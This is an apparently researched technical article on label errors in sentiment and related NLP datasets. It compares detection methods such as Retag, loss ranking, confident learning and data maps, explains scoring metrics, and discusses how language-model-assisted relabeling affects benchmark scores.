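Testing a model on reviews written after its training text was collected can show whether it learned patterns or memorized labels. A model that has learned to associate late parcels with negative labels will also do so on new reviews, while one that has only memorized old labels will not.

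Northcutt and colleagues scored image models against both the original and the corrected labels, but nobody seems to have published the same test for IMDB or SST-2. The nearest equivalent is in *LlamBERT*, where people judged 100 IMDB reviews for which one model's prediction differed from the label. That sample left out any wrong labels that the model had also predicted.

### What researchers still use the datasets for

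IMDB and SST-2 no longer seem important for comparing leading models. By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to 23rd place in the GLUE ranking, according to Declerck and colleagues. *SuperGLUE*, which replaced GLUE with harder tasks, has no sentiment task. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) still included IMDB in a broad comparison, but in the 2026 scores the top three models are within 0.3 points of each other, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scores slightly higher than GPT-4o.

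The datasets remain useful for testing methods. Turkmen and colleagues used IMDB to study how to choose models whose answers complement each other, and *Poodle* used it to test whether a small, cheap classifier can replace a large language model. Other researchers add errors to IMDB or Yelp labels to study training on mislabeled data, or use the real errors to test methods for detecting label errors.

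## Automatic methods for finding label errors, compared

People have checked the suspected label errors in IMDB and the Amazon reviews, so both datasets are useful for comparing automatic ways to find such errors. These methods produce a list of items for people to reread. Klie and colleagues divide them into *flaggers*, which give a yes-or-no verdict on each item, and *scorers*, which rank all items from most to least suspect. A flagger fixes the number of reviews to reread, while a scorer lets people start with the most suspect reviews and stop when errors become too rare to be worth the effort.

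### How the methods work

The simplest flagger, which Klie and colleagues call Retag, flags every item whose given label differs from a classifier's out-of-sample prediction. It doesn't use the classifier's confidence, so it flags a review labeled "negative" whether the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 51% or 99%.

Loss ranking orders items by the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the given label. This loss is 0.05 for a probability of 95% and 3.0 for a probability of 5%. Ranking by the probability itself, which Klie and colleagues call Classification Uncertainty, gives the same order.

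If all three methods use the same predictions for two-class sentiment, they select from the same ordered list and differ mainly in how far down the list they go. Retag flags an example when the classifier disagrees with its label, which happens exactly when the classifier gives that label a probability below 50%. The flagged examples are therefore the ones with the highest loss. Confident learning's margin is twice the probability of the given label minus 1, so ranking by margin gives the same order as ranking by loss.

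Data maps, also known as dataset cartography, score each item by the probability a classifier gives its assigned label, averaged over all passes through the training data. Suppose a rave review is labeled "negative". Over five passes, the probability of "negative" might rise from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95 as the classifier memorizes the label. For a correctly labeled review, the probability of its label might go from 0.80 to 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99. The two probabilities are close after the last pass, but the mislabeled review averages 0.42 and the correctly labeled one 0.94. The method needs only one training run and no cross-validation.

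Two related methods, Curriculum Spotter and Leitner Spotter, also use a model's behavior during training to find label errors. Curriculum Spotter starts with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones, while Leitner Spotter repeats difficult examples more often. Both flag the examples that remain difficult as possibly mislabeled.

Ensembles combine several classifiers. Diverse Ensemble uses classifiers built in different ways and flags an item if most of them disagree with its label. Barnes and colleagues used a stricter rule that required all the classifiers to disagree. Projection Ensemble trains many simple classifiers on different random compressions of the same data. Label Aggregation runs one classifier repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, then merges the answers into one. A Borda count combines entire rankings. For 25,000 reviews, the top review in each ranking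 gets 25,000 points, the next gets 24,999 and so on, and the reviews are then ordered by their total points.

Other methods convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Mean Distance ranks items by how far they are from the average embedding of all items with the same label. A second method flags an item if its nearest neighbors have mixed labels. Distance may not reflect sentiment well, because a positive and a negative review of the same film share much of their vocabulary and may be closer to each other than either is to reviews of other films that share its verdict.

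Another weakness of the nearest-neighbor method is that it ignores the item's own label. If a rave review is wrongly labeled "negative" and all its neighbors are labeled "positive", the neighbors' labels aren't mixed, so the method doesn't flag the review. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), a study of images, includes a version that avoids this problem by checking whether most of the ten nearest examples have a different label from the item.

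Two more of the methods ignore the given label. Prediction Margin ranks texts by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, and Dropout Uncertainty ranks them by how much the predictions vary when random parts of the network are switched off. Both find texts that are hard to classify. A clearly positive review labeled "negative" would be near the bottom of either ranking, because the classifier predicts "positive" with high confidence.

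### Scoring a search for rare errors

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are label errors, and *recall* is the share of all label errors that the method flags. The F1 score combines them:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The usual score for a ranking is *average precision*, which is the precision of the list up to and including each label error, averaged over all the errors. If a dataset has three label errors and they rank first, third and sixth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is 0.72. A random ranking scores about the same as the error rate, or 0.02 if 2% of the labels are wrong.

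Other summary scores can be misleadingly high when errors are rare. If 500 of 25,000 reviews are label errors, a method that flags nothing is right about 98% of the labels. Another common score, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen label error ranks above a randomly chosen correct label. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

Suppose a method ranks 25,000 reviews and puts all 500 label errors in the top 2,500, spread evenly among 2,000 correctly labeled reviews. Each error then ranks above the 22,500 reviews further down and, on average, above half of the 2,000, so the area under the ROC curve is 23,500/24,500, or 0.96. But four out of five of the top 2,500 reviews have correct labels, so the average precision is only about 0.20. If half of the 25,000 labels were wrong and the method separated them from the correct ones equally well, the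 area would still be 0.96 but the average precision would be about 0.92.

Klie and colleagues therefore advise against using the ROC area for this task. They suspect that its use explains why an earlier study reported very high scores for Dropout Uncertainty. In their own tests, the method's average precision was only around 0.2, even on easy data where other methods scored perfectly.

Wang and Mueller (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data*, also report *lift*, how many times more common errors are at the top of a ranking than in the whole dataset. They ranked news sentences by how likely each was to contain a wrongly labeled name. Ranking by the least probable label in each sentence gave an area under the precision-recall curve (nearly the same as average precision) of 0.44. Counting confident learning's yes-or-no flags in each sentence, which discards information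 about how suspect each label is, gave 0.31.

### The test of 18 methods

Klie and colleagues reimplemented 18 methods and tested them on nine English datasets. Fifteen of the methods work for classifying whole texts, and three of the datasets (IMDB, SST and ATIS) are for this task. IMDB has errors that people confirmed. In SST and ATIS, Klie and colleagues injected random errors into about 5% of the labels. ATIS contains travel inquiries sorted into 22 classes by what the customer wants.

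The table gives F1 for the flaggers and average precision for the scorers, so scores are comparable only within each group.

| Method | Score | IMDB | SST | ATIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | F1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Retag | F1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Label Aggregation | F1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Diverse Ensemble | F1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Projection Ensemble | F1 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
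| Borda count of three rankings | average precision | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Leitner Spotter | average precision | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Curriculum Spotter | average precision | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Loss ranking | average precision | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Data map confidence | average precision | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Dropout Uncertainty | average precision | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Prediction Margin | average precision | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
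| Nearest neighbors | average precision | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Mean Distance | average precision | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| *Random ranking* | average precision | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The remaining method, Item Response Theory, scored almost zero on all three. It estimates how well each item separates good classifiers from bad ones, and probably needs far more classifiers than the seven used here.

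The three rankings that ignore the given label are close to random on IMDB. Klie and colleagues attribute the poor results of the distance-based methods to the quality of the embeddings and the difficulty of measuring distance between long lists of numbers. Among the better methods, complicated ones have no clear advantage over Retag and loss ranking. The Borda count is best or joint best on all three datasets, but it requires running several other methods first, and its results depend on which rankings it combines. In a preliminary test on names in news articles, combining the three best rankings gave an average precision of 0.90, while combining all of them gave 0.35.

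Data maps did much better than loss ranking on SST, where the errors are random, but slightly worse on IMDB, where they are real. This fits the finding by Merdjanovska and colleagues that a model learns random errors late in training but real ones from the start. Data maps average over all of training, which helps only if the model doesn't learn the wrong labels early on.

The SST scores are lower than one would expect for random errors. Klie and colleagues report how Retag's results changed without cross-validation. These changes imply that, with cross-validation, Retag flagged about 19% of the sentences and found more than 80% of the injected errors. Only about one flag in five was correct. One likely cause is that the test had only two classes but used 8,544 sentences, the size of the full SST training set, which includes neutral sentences. If Klie and colleagues assigned neutral sentences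 to those two classes, about a fifth of the sentences had no good label for a classifier to predict.

### An answer key made by one of the contestants

On IMDB, the same calculation suggests that Retag flagged about 1,500 reviews and found about two thirds of the 499 known errors, with a precision of about 22%. But the answer key contains only errors that confident learning had flagged in the original audit. If another method finds an error that confident learning missed, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm.

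Scoring a method only against errors that another method found can greatly lower its measured precision. Chong and colleagues had people check the 1,310 reviews at the top of their own loss ranking, and 909 were label errors, including no-majority items, a precision of 69%. Confident learning's list contained only 541 errors by the same standard. If those 541 had been the answer key, the loss ranking's precision would have been at most 41%.

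The original run of confident learning would by definition have had 100% recall, and with 1,310 flags its F1 score would have been at least 0.55. When Klie and colleagues ran the method again with their own classifiers, it scored 0.33. Scores against the key therefore partly measure how closely a method resembles the original run, which used the simple classifier FastText. The key also relies on the votes of the first group of crowd workers, many of whom hardly read the reviews.

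The IMDB scores in the benchmark are probably too low for every method, and differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little. When errors are injected, every wrong label is known except any that were already in the data, but injected errors are easier to find than real ones.

A better answer key requires reviewing every item, whether or not any method has flagged it. Larson and Leach (2026) did this for all 400,000 pages in a collection of scanned documents in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, and found that about 10.5% had wrong labels. Nobody has done the same for a large sentiment dataset.

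Klie and colleagues also examined which errors the methods missed in a set of news texts with labeled names. They classed 165 of the 293 errors as hard because fewer than a quarter of the methods found them. About three quarters of these were inconsistencies, such as a sports team labeled as a place in one article and an organization in another. A classifier can't easily detect a wrong label if the same error appears throughout its training data. Sentiment datasets in which annotators disagreed about where "neutral" ends probably have the same problem.

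### Loss ranking with a stronger model

Chong and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on the labeled training set and ranked the test items by loss. They compared this with confident learning based on weaker classifiers, using FastText for the reviews and a small neural network for two other tasks, labeling parts of speech in tweets and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The errors in those two tasks also came from human annotators.

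The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve. The ensemble averages the probabilities from three versions of DeBERTa.

| Dataset | Weak model, loss ranking | Weak model, confident learning | DeBERTa, loss ranking | DeBERTa ensemble, loss ranking | DeBERTa ensemble, confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | – | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Amazon | – | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
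| Tweets, 5% errors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Tweets, crowd's majority labels | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs, 5% errors | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The figures for reviews are rougher than the others because nobody has checked all the reviews. Chong and colleagues calculated the area only for the part of each list that people had read, and assumed that 5% of all labels, or 1,250 in each test set, were wrong. If the true number is higher, all the areas in that row are too high by the same factor, and if it is lower, they are too low.

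This cut-off explains the low scores of 0.20 and 0.17 in the last column. With the DeBERTa ensemble, confident learning flagged only 316 IMDB reviews, of which 276 (87%) were errors. Those 276 are only 22% of the assumed 1,250 errors, so the area could not exceed 0.22. The top 316 reviews in the loss ranking also contained 276 errors, and the two lists were almost identical. On Amazon, confident learning flagged 381 reviews, of which 260 were errors, while the top 381 in the loss ranking contained 291. Adding confident learning therefore made no difference on IMDB and made results slightly worse on Amazon.

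Nearly all of the improvement from 0.24 to 0.58 on IMDB probably comes from the stronger model. Chong and colleagues didn't report loss ranking with FastText on IMDB, which would have settled the question, but they made the equivalent comparison on the other tasks. On the tweets with 5% errors, switching from confident learning to loss ranking with the same weak model changed nothing, while switching to DeBERTa added 0.36. On the sentence pairs, the change of method added 0.03 and the change of model added 0.34.

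Two other results support this explanation. When Chong and colleagues tried 13 language models on the tweets, a model's overall loss very closely predicted its precision in finding errors. Klie and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers usually detected errors better in text classification. The rank correlations were about 0.5 for confident learning and loss ranking, and 0.6 for Retag.

The comparison on Amazon was less even than the one on IMDB. The 1,000 reviews from confident learning were a random sample of a list that covered 5.3% of the collection, whereas the 1,000 from DeBERTa were the top 4% of its ranking. Precision is usually lower further down a ranking, so some of DeBERTa's advantage may come from using only its top-ranked reviews.

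The ensemble found only slightly more errors than the single model on the review datasets: 909 versus 896 on IMDB, and 660 versus 639 on Amazon.

### When a better model finds fewer errors

A stronger model helps only if its predictions differ from the wrong labels. On the tweets labeled by crowd majority vote, DeBERTa raised the area by only 0.07, probably because it had learned many of the crowd's errors.

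The scanned documents are a more extreme case. About 10.5% of their labels are wrong, but according to Larson and Leach, the best published model matches 98.8% of the given labels. Retag with this model would flag only the other 1.2%, so it could find at most about a ninth of the errors, even if every flag were correct. Learned errors are probably not the only reason for the high agreement, since 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set. A model may have memorized a wrong label from the training copy and repeated it on the test copy.

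When review labels come from star ratings, a classifier's high measured accuracy doesn't prove it is good at finding label errors, because it may have learned some of the errors, as with the late parcels. Combining several classifiers trained on the same labels won't solve this, because they can all learn the same pattern.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, break each method into three choices: whether the model judges items it was trained on, how to measure its disagreement with the label, and how to combine results from different stages of training. They measure the share of label errors that would remain if someone reread as many items as there are errors and corrected every error among those items.

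No method was best in all of their tests, which used image and tabular data but no text. The most reliable method averages the probability a model gives each class over all passes through the training data, then compares the average for the given label with the highest average for any other class. With two classes, this produces the same ranking as data map confidence, so Klie and colleagues' IMDB results are a direct test of this method on sentiment data. It did slightly worse there than ordinary loss ranking.

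Pickler and colleagues also found that out-of-sample predictions don't consistently improve detection. This seems to contradict Klie and colleagues, whose loss ranking lost 62 points of recall on IMDB without cross-validation. But they used the predictions of a fully trained model, which had already memorized many wrong labels, while Pickler and colleagues averaged over all of training, including the early stages. Cross-validation matters less for a test set that comes with a separate training set, as IMDB's does, because a model trained on one can make out-of-sample predictions for the other.

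In *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) compared confident learning with data maps on three Russian datasets: forum posts labeled by emotion, sentences labeled as acceptable Russian or not, and sentence pairs labeled by whether the first implies the second. They removed all flagged items from the training set, retrained the same model and measured its F1 score. As a control, they removed the same number of items at random.

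| | Emotions | Acceptability | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 49,123 | 8,524 | 2,337 |
| Removed by confident learning | 3.7% | 18.4% | 35.5% |
| Removed by data maps | 9.3% | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| **F1 score** | | | |
| Nothing removed | 0.935 | 0.664 | 0.644 |
| After confident learning | 0.932 | 0.626 | 0.658 |
| After random removal of as many | 0.933 | 0.610 | 0.523 |
| After data maps | 0.926 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
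| After random removal of as many | 0.924 | 0.630 | 0.585 |

Removing the flagged items gave better scores than removing random items in five of the six comparisons, but it beat training on the full set only once, when confident learning removed more than a third of the sentence pairs. That gain was 1.3 points, or about four of the roughly 290 test examples. Shevchenko and Bruches ran each experiment only once, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

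Confident learning flagged 35.5% of the examples, which the study interprets as a sign of many label errors. A weak classifier is a simpler explanation. Its F1 score was 0.644, so it probably got about a third of the examples wrong, and confident learning flags many items on which a classifier disagrees with the label. Nobody checked the flagged items, so the study can't show what share were real errors.

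In the acceptability data, 1,289 of the 1,567 examples that confident learning flagged came from the rarer class, "unacceptable", and data maps produced a similar imbalance. Classifiers tend to predict the common class too often, so their predictions often conflict with correct labels in the rare one. Deleting flagged items unchecked could therefore remove many correctly labeled negative comments from a mostly positive sentiment dataset.

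Confident learning and data maps required similar amounts of computation in Shevchenko and Bruches's experiment, although they describe data maps as more computationally efficient. Confident learning involved training four models for three passes each on three quarters of the data, equivalent to nine passes over the full set. The data map needed ten passes, plus a round of predictions after each.

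The label-swap audit in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* takes much less computing time than confident learning. It uses an already trained model and took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while confident learning needed four further training runs and about 23 minutes. When some classes were more likely than others to be mislabeled, the audit also separated wrong labels from right ones better in every run. The same advantage has not yet been shown on sentiment data.

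### The reviewing effort for 25,000 reviews

For a dataset the size of the IMDB test set, people's reading time matters more than computing time. Chong and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to train one model on IMDB, so training the 25 models from which they chose their ensemble took only about eight hours. The table assumes that five people read each selected review for 24 seconds each. "Label errors" includes reviews for which no label won a majority.

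| Selection from 25,000 reviews | Reviews to reread | Label errors | Correctable errors | Reviews per correctable error | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, top of the loss ranking | 316 | 276 | 168 | 1.9 | 11 hours |
| IMDB, more of the loss ranking | 1,310 | 909 | 328 | 4.0 | 44 hours |
| IMDB, confident learning with FastText | 1,310 | 541 | 183 | 7.2 | 44 hours |
| IMDB, every review | 25,000 | at least 909 | at least 328 | at most 76 | 833 hours |
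| Amazon, top of the loss ranking | 381 | 291 | 226 | 1.7 | 13 hours |
| Amazon, more of the loss ranking | 1,000 | 660 | 517 | 1.9 | 33 hours |
| Amazon, confident learning with FastText | 1,330 | 680 | 480 | 2.8 | 44 hours |

The last row gives the results for the full Amazon collection, scaled down to 25,000 reviews. Confident learning finds about as many errors in that collection as the loss ranking does, but people have to read a third more reviews.

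On IMDB, the share of reviews with correctable errors falls quickly further down the loss ranking. The first 316 reviews contain 168 correctable errors, while the next 994 contain only 160, or one for every 6.2 reviews. Someone who mainly wants to correct obvious mistakes could stop early. On Amazon, the share falls much more slowly, so it makes sense to read further.

Retag flags every item where the classifier disagrees with the label, so the number of items to recheck depends on the classifier. People would have to reread about 2,780 IMDB reviews with the 2011 method of Maas and colleagues, which matched 88.89% of the labels, and about 1,020 with the 2022 combination of RoBERTa and document vectors, which matched 95.94%. In the benchmark by Klie and colleagues, checking Retag's roughly 1,500 flags would take about 50 hours.

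None of these lists is complete. If 1,250 of the IMDB labels are wrong, as Chong and colleagues assumed, 341 errors remain after people have read the top 1,310 reviews. The tweet results suggest how much further reading would help. For tweets with 5% errors, rereading as many items as there were errors found 66% of them, and rereading twice as many found 88%. For tweets with the crowd's majority labels, doubling the number reread raised the share found from 48% to only 65%. Doubling the IMDB list from 1,250 to 2,500 reviews would add about 42 hours of reading.

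## Language models as second annotators, and how labels are corrected

A classifier used to find label errors can learn those errors if it is trained on the same labels. General-purpose language models may avoid this because they can label a text from a written instruction alone. Researchers use them as second annotators. The model labels every item without seeing the dataset's label, and experts then read the items where the two labels differ.

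Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested this on four datasets that label whether a text is factually consistent with its source, none of them a sentiment dataset. They took 160 examples from each and asked GPT-4 and PaLM2 to answer 0 or 1, using four differently worded prompts. They measured the models' confidence as the average probability of the chosen answer. Two of the paper's authors then independently labeled the disputed examples without seeing the given label or the models' answer, and discussed the cases where they differed.

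| Dataset | Text to check | Models disagree with label | Label errors found | Errors as share of disagreements | Lower bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | news summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | replies in a dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | claims about Wikipedia text | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% | 3.0% |

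The lower bounds account for the small samples but not for errors the models shared with the annotators, because nobody reread the examples where the models matched the given label.

The percentages imply 182 disagreements, of which 84 (46%) were label errors. Replacing every disputed label with the models' answer would therefore have introduced slightly more errors than it fixed. But when the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

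The experts read 222 examples, somewhat more than the 182 implied by the percentages. They agreed on only 76% of them at first, and on 93% after discussion. Most changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had noticed a contradiction that the other had missed.

Nahum and colleagues scored nine models against the original and the corrected labels. They ranked them by the area under the ROC curve. Four of the nine show the pattern:

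| Model | ROC area, original | ROC area, corrected | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 73% | 83% | 3rd to 1st |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 74% | 83% | 4th, unchanged |
| DeBERTa, first trained on sentence inference | 0.93 | 0.91 | 87% | 87% | 1st to 2nd |
| DeBERTa | 0.84 | 0.80 | 76% | 73% | 2nd to 8th |

Both versions of DeBERTa were trained on labels from these datasets, while the other models were prompted. By the two-class formula, GPT-4 gave the corrected label on roughly 88% of the 84 relabeled examples and plain DeBERTa on only about 39%. DeBERTa had probably learned some of the label errors. Nahum and colleagues suggest that it had learned to answer "consistent" too rarely because that answer is too rare in the original labels.

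### Language models on IMDB and SST

No one seems to have carried out the full procedure on IMDB, SST, Yelp or Amazon, but two studies did part of it.

In *LlamBERT*, GPT-4 matched 96.40% of the labels in the full IMDB test set and disagreed with the other 900. Nobody reread those 900 reviews. People did judge 100 of the reviews misclassified by a RoBERTa model, which was trained on IMDB and scored 96.68%. They sided with the model on 39 and with the label on 32, and called the other 29 mixed or neutral. Those 29 included reviews that never discuss the film and reviews that call it so bad that it is good.

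The difference between 39 reviews and 32 could easily be chance, so it is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the model was closer to human judgment than the labels were. The sample is more useful for estimating how many labels are wrong. RoBERTa's prediction differed from the label on about 830 reviews in the test set, and if 39% of those labels are wrong, about 320 are correctable errors, with a sampling interval of roughly 240 to 410. An earlier check of the reviews with the highest loss found 328 errors. The two sets of errors probably overlap, but different people judged them, so the similar counts give some reassurance that the estimate is about right.

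In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 150,030 phrases and sentences from SST as positive, neutral or negative. Its labels matched about 71% of the human labels. Nearly all the disagreements involved the neutral class, and only 2,735 items, or 1.8%, had opposite labels. In 2,505 of those, people had chosen "positive" and GPT-4o "negative".

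Two researchers read 457 of the opposite verdicts and sorted them by likely cause. Some depended on knowledge from outside the text, such as the film's intended audience or the director's other work, and others on wording, such as sarcasm or double negation. The published examples include clear mistakes by GPT-4o, which called "The video game is a lot more fun than the film" positive. They also include doubtful human labels, such as negative for "Shrewd feminist fairy tale", whose average rating of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 was just under the study's cut-off of 0.4. A newer model would probably make fewer clear mistakes, but it would still disagree with labels that depend on where someone put the cut-off.

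### Corrections in logic and emotion data

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) corrected part of FOLIO, a dataset for testing whether models can translate English into formal logic. Two reviewers trained in logic checked all 275 entries in the validation set and found wrong translations in 117 of them (42.5%). They marked ambiguity separately from error. In 49 entries the English allowed several defensible translations, and 37 of those entries also contained a wrong translation.

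Measured accuracy rose from 50.9% to 74.2% for Gemma 4, from 48.4% to 61.5% for GPT-4o-mini and from 47.5% to 58.5% for Qwen3. Some of these gains may come from changes to the prompts rather than from the corrected reference answers, because the models also received a corrected list of the logical symbols to use.

Brunello and colleagues also tested a way to save reading time. A language model judges each translation as right, wrong or uncertain and proposes a replacement where needed. A person then reads the uncertain entries first, then the ones judged wrong. In a simulation with a perfect reviewer, the reviewer had to read 20% of the FOLIO entries before 90% were correct, compared with 76% when reading in random order. The method relies on accepting the model's replacements in entries that nobody reads.

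That trade-off is good when 42% of the labels are wrong, but poor for a dataset with few errors. The same method introduced errors into up to 5% of 213 translations already known to be correct. If it did the same to IMDB, where the known error rate is a few percent, it could add more errors than it removed.

Öhman and Koufakou tried a small revision of emotion labels. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 240 items from three datasets: 180 that looked suspect and 60 unflagged controls. For each item, the model was given the text, the assigned labels and the list of possible labels, and it identified labels that were unsupported or missing. The researchers applied its suggested changes to 62 training items and retrained their classifiers.

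The revision gave no consistent benefit. Average F1 across the emotions rose by 0.002 on GoEmotions and fell by 0.007 and 0.001 on the other two datasets. But the revision changed only 31 of GoEmotions' 43,410 training comments, and at most 0.4% of any training set, so a visible gain would have been surprising even if every change was right. It also left the test labels unchanged. Because the 180 items were chosen for looking suspect, the number of objections does not measure how common errors are in the datasets.

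### Errors and legitimate disagreement

A model that disagrees with a label may have found an error, or it may have picked another defensible answer. Asking annotators to explain their labels is one way to tell these cases apart. For the VariErr dataset, four experts labeled 500 sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, and explained each choice. They later reviewed all the explanations, and a label counted as an error if the people who had chosen it no longer accepted their own reasons.

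*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the experts with language models. Each model wrote explanations for every possible label and then scored how well each explanation supported its label. If all the explanations for a label scored below a threshold, the label counted as an error.

Three of the four models produced explanations for all three labels of every pair, whereas the experts had used an average of 1.76 labels per pair. The models also gave high scores when they scored one explanation at a time, with averages of 0.71 to 0.85. Their scores were lower when they saw the competing explanations side by side, and the average for the 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Zuo and colleagues report that removing the errors found this way improved a trained model more than removing the errors found by the experts. They measured improvement by how well the model predicted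 the spread of opinion among annotators, which isn't the same as accuracy.

The method should also work on sentiment, although they didn't test it there. A model should find no good argument for labeling a rave review "negative", but it should be able to argue for either label when a review praises the acting and pans the script.

### Estimating errors in the whole dataset

Experts who read only the disputed items learn nothing about the rest. A sound correction therefore starts with two groups: all the flagged items, and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The readers should see them mixed together, without either label. The two groups then combine into one estimate:

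> estimated error rate = (errors among flagged items + unflagged items × error rate in the sample) ÷ all items

Suppose a model flags 1,310 of the 25,000 reviews in a test set, and readers find 328 correctable errors among them, as they did at the top of the IMDB loss ranking. The readers also check 2,000 of the other 23,690 reviews and find 20 correctable errors (an invented figure). This 1% rate suggests about 237 errors among all the unflagged reviews, for a total of 565, or 2.3% of the test set. Counting only the errors found in flagged reviews would give 1.3%.

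Only the sample adds sampling error, because the readers checked every flagged review. If *p* is the error rate in a sample of *n* items, the 95% margin for the whole set is about

> 1.96 × (unflagged items ÷ all items) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In the example this is 0.4 percentage points. An exact binomial interval is safer when the sample contains only a few errors. Nahum and colleagues used one for their lower bounds. Even if a sample of 2,000 reviews contains no errors, the error rate among the unflagged reviews could still be about 0.15%.

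Reading 3,310 randomly chosen reviews would give nearly as good an estimate, with a margin of about 0.5 points, but it would find only about 75 of the errors, while the two-part check finds 348. Correcting those would leave about 217 errors, so the accuracy ceiling on the corrected test set would be 99.1%. No-majority items need a separate estimate, made in the same way.

With five readers per review and 24 seconds per reading, the whole check takes about 110 hours. Model labels are cheap by comparison. Nahum and colleagues paid about $4.50 to run one GPT-4 prompt on 640 examples.

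### Relabeling, removing or keeping several labels

The obvious remedy for a correctable error is to replace the label. Items with no majority label are harder to handle, and the choice of treatment can change a score by more than most differences between models.

The next table shows this for an invented classifier that matches 96.4% of the given labels in the 25,000 reviews. The counts of 328 correctable errors and 581 no-majority items come from the IMDB loss ranking. The classifier gives the corrected label on 280 of the 328 errors and matches the given label on 240 of the 581 no-majority items.

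| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep all given labels | 96.4% |
| Relabel the correctable errors | 97.3% |
| Relabel them and give half credit on no-majority items | 97.5% |
| Relabel them and remove the no-majority items | 98.7% |
| Relabel them and accept either label on no-majority items | 98.7% |
| Remove both groups | 98.8% |

The classifier gives the same answers in every row.

Relabeling raises a model's score if the model predicts the new label more often than the old one. A model that had learned most of the label errors would lose points, as DeBERTa did on the factual-consistency data.

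Removing items raises a model's score if the model does worse on them than on the rest, as it usually does on hard items. When Brunello and colleagues left out the ambiguous entries of the corrected FOLIO set, the three models gained between 6.5 and 8.5 points. In MALLS, another logic dataset, Gemma 4 gained 7.9 points but the other two models lost 2.7, although only 49 sentences were left. Removing mixed reviews from a test set also makes the task easier, and the test can no longer show how a classifier handles the mixed reviews that people will keep writing.

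Storing several labels per item keeps the hard items in the dataset, but researchers must then decide how to score them. Accepting either answer marks every model correct on those items. Giving credit in proportion to the annotators' votes avoids this, but then no model can reach perfect accuracy, because the best possible answer to a three-to-two split earns 0.6. If a classifier outputs probabilities, researchers can instead compare them with the distribution of votes. This favors classifiers whose probabilities are more evenly split on the texts that people disagree about.

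Suspect examples can be removed more freely from training data, where a few missing examples rarely matter. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, added errors to the IMDB training labels and ranked the reviews by how far their labels differed from those of similar reviews. They either removed the most suspect reviews or relabeled them automatically, then retrained the model. Removal gave higher test accuracy in four of six comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.0 points, while relabeling did better in the other two, by at most 0.2 points. Relabeling also adds a new error to the training data whenever it changes a label that was correct.

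Their results also suggest that a larger model is not necessarily a better detector. With 5% random errors, detection accuracy was 65% when they measured similarity with a BERT model trained on the reviews, and 24% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had no such training. However, they used only Llama's internal representation of each review and did not prompt it for a judgment.

Replacing all the training labels with a language model's answers looks even worse. In *LlamBERT*, Llama 2's labels differed from the given ones on 4.6% of the training reviews. A RoBERTa model scored 94.8% when trained on Llama 2's labels and 96.5% when trained on the given labels. The test labels, like the given training labels, come from star ratings. This favors the model trained on the given labels, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

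### Whether correction favors the model that guided it

The main objection to correcting labels with a model's help is that the corrected test set will favour that model and others like it. Chong and colleagues raise this objection about their own method. The study by Nahum and colleagues shows how it can happen even when careful experts make the corrections. The experts could change a label only where GPT-4 and PaLM2 together had given a different one, so every change moved the labels towards those two models' answers. Errors that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the test set and counted as correct answers. After the corrections, GPT-4 rose to first place and PaLM2 rose from sixth to third.

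This doesn't make the gains illusory, because scores also rose for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral, which weren't used to choose the examples. But it does make the new ranking less reliable, especially DeBERTa's fall. It also weakens the paper's finding that flipping suspect training labels improved a trained model, because GPT-4 and PaLM2 were used to guide the changes to both the training and test labels.

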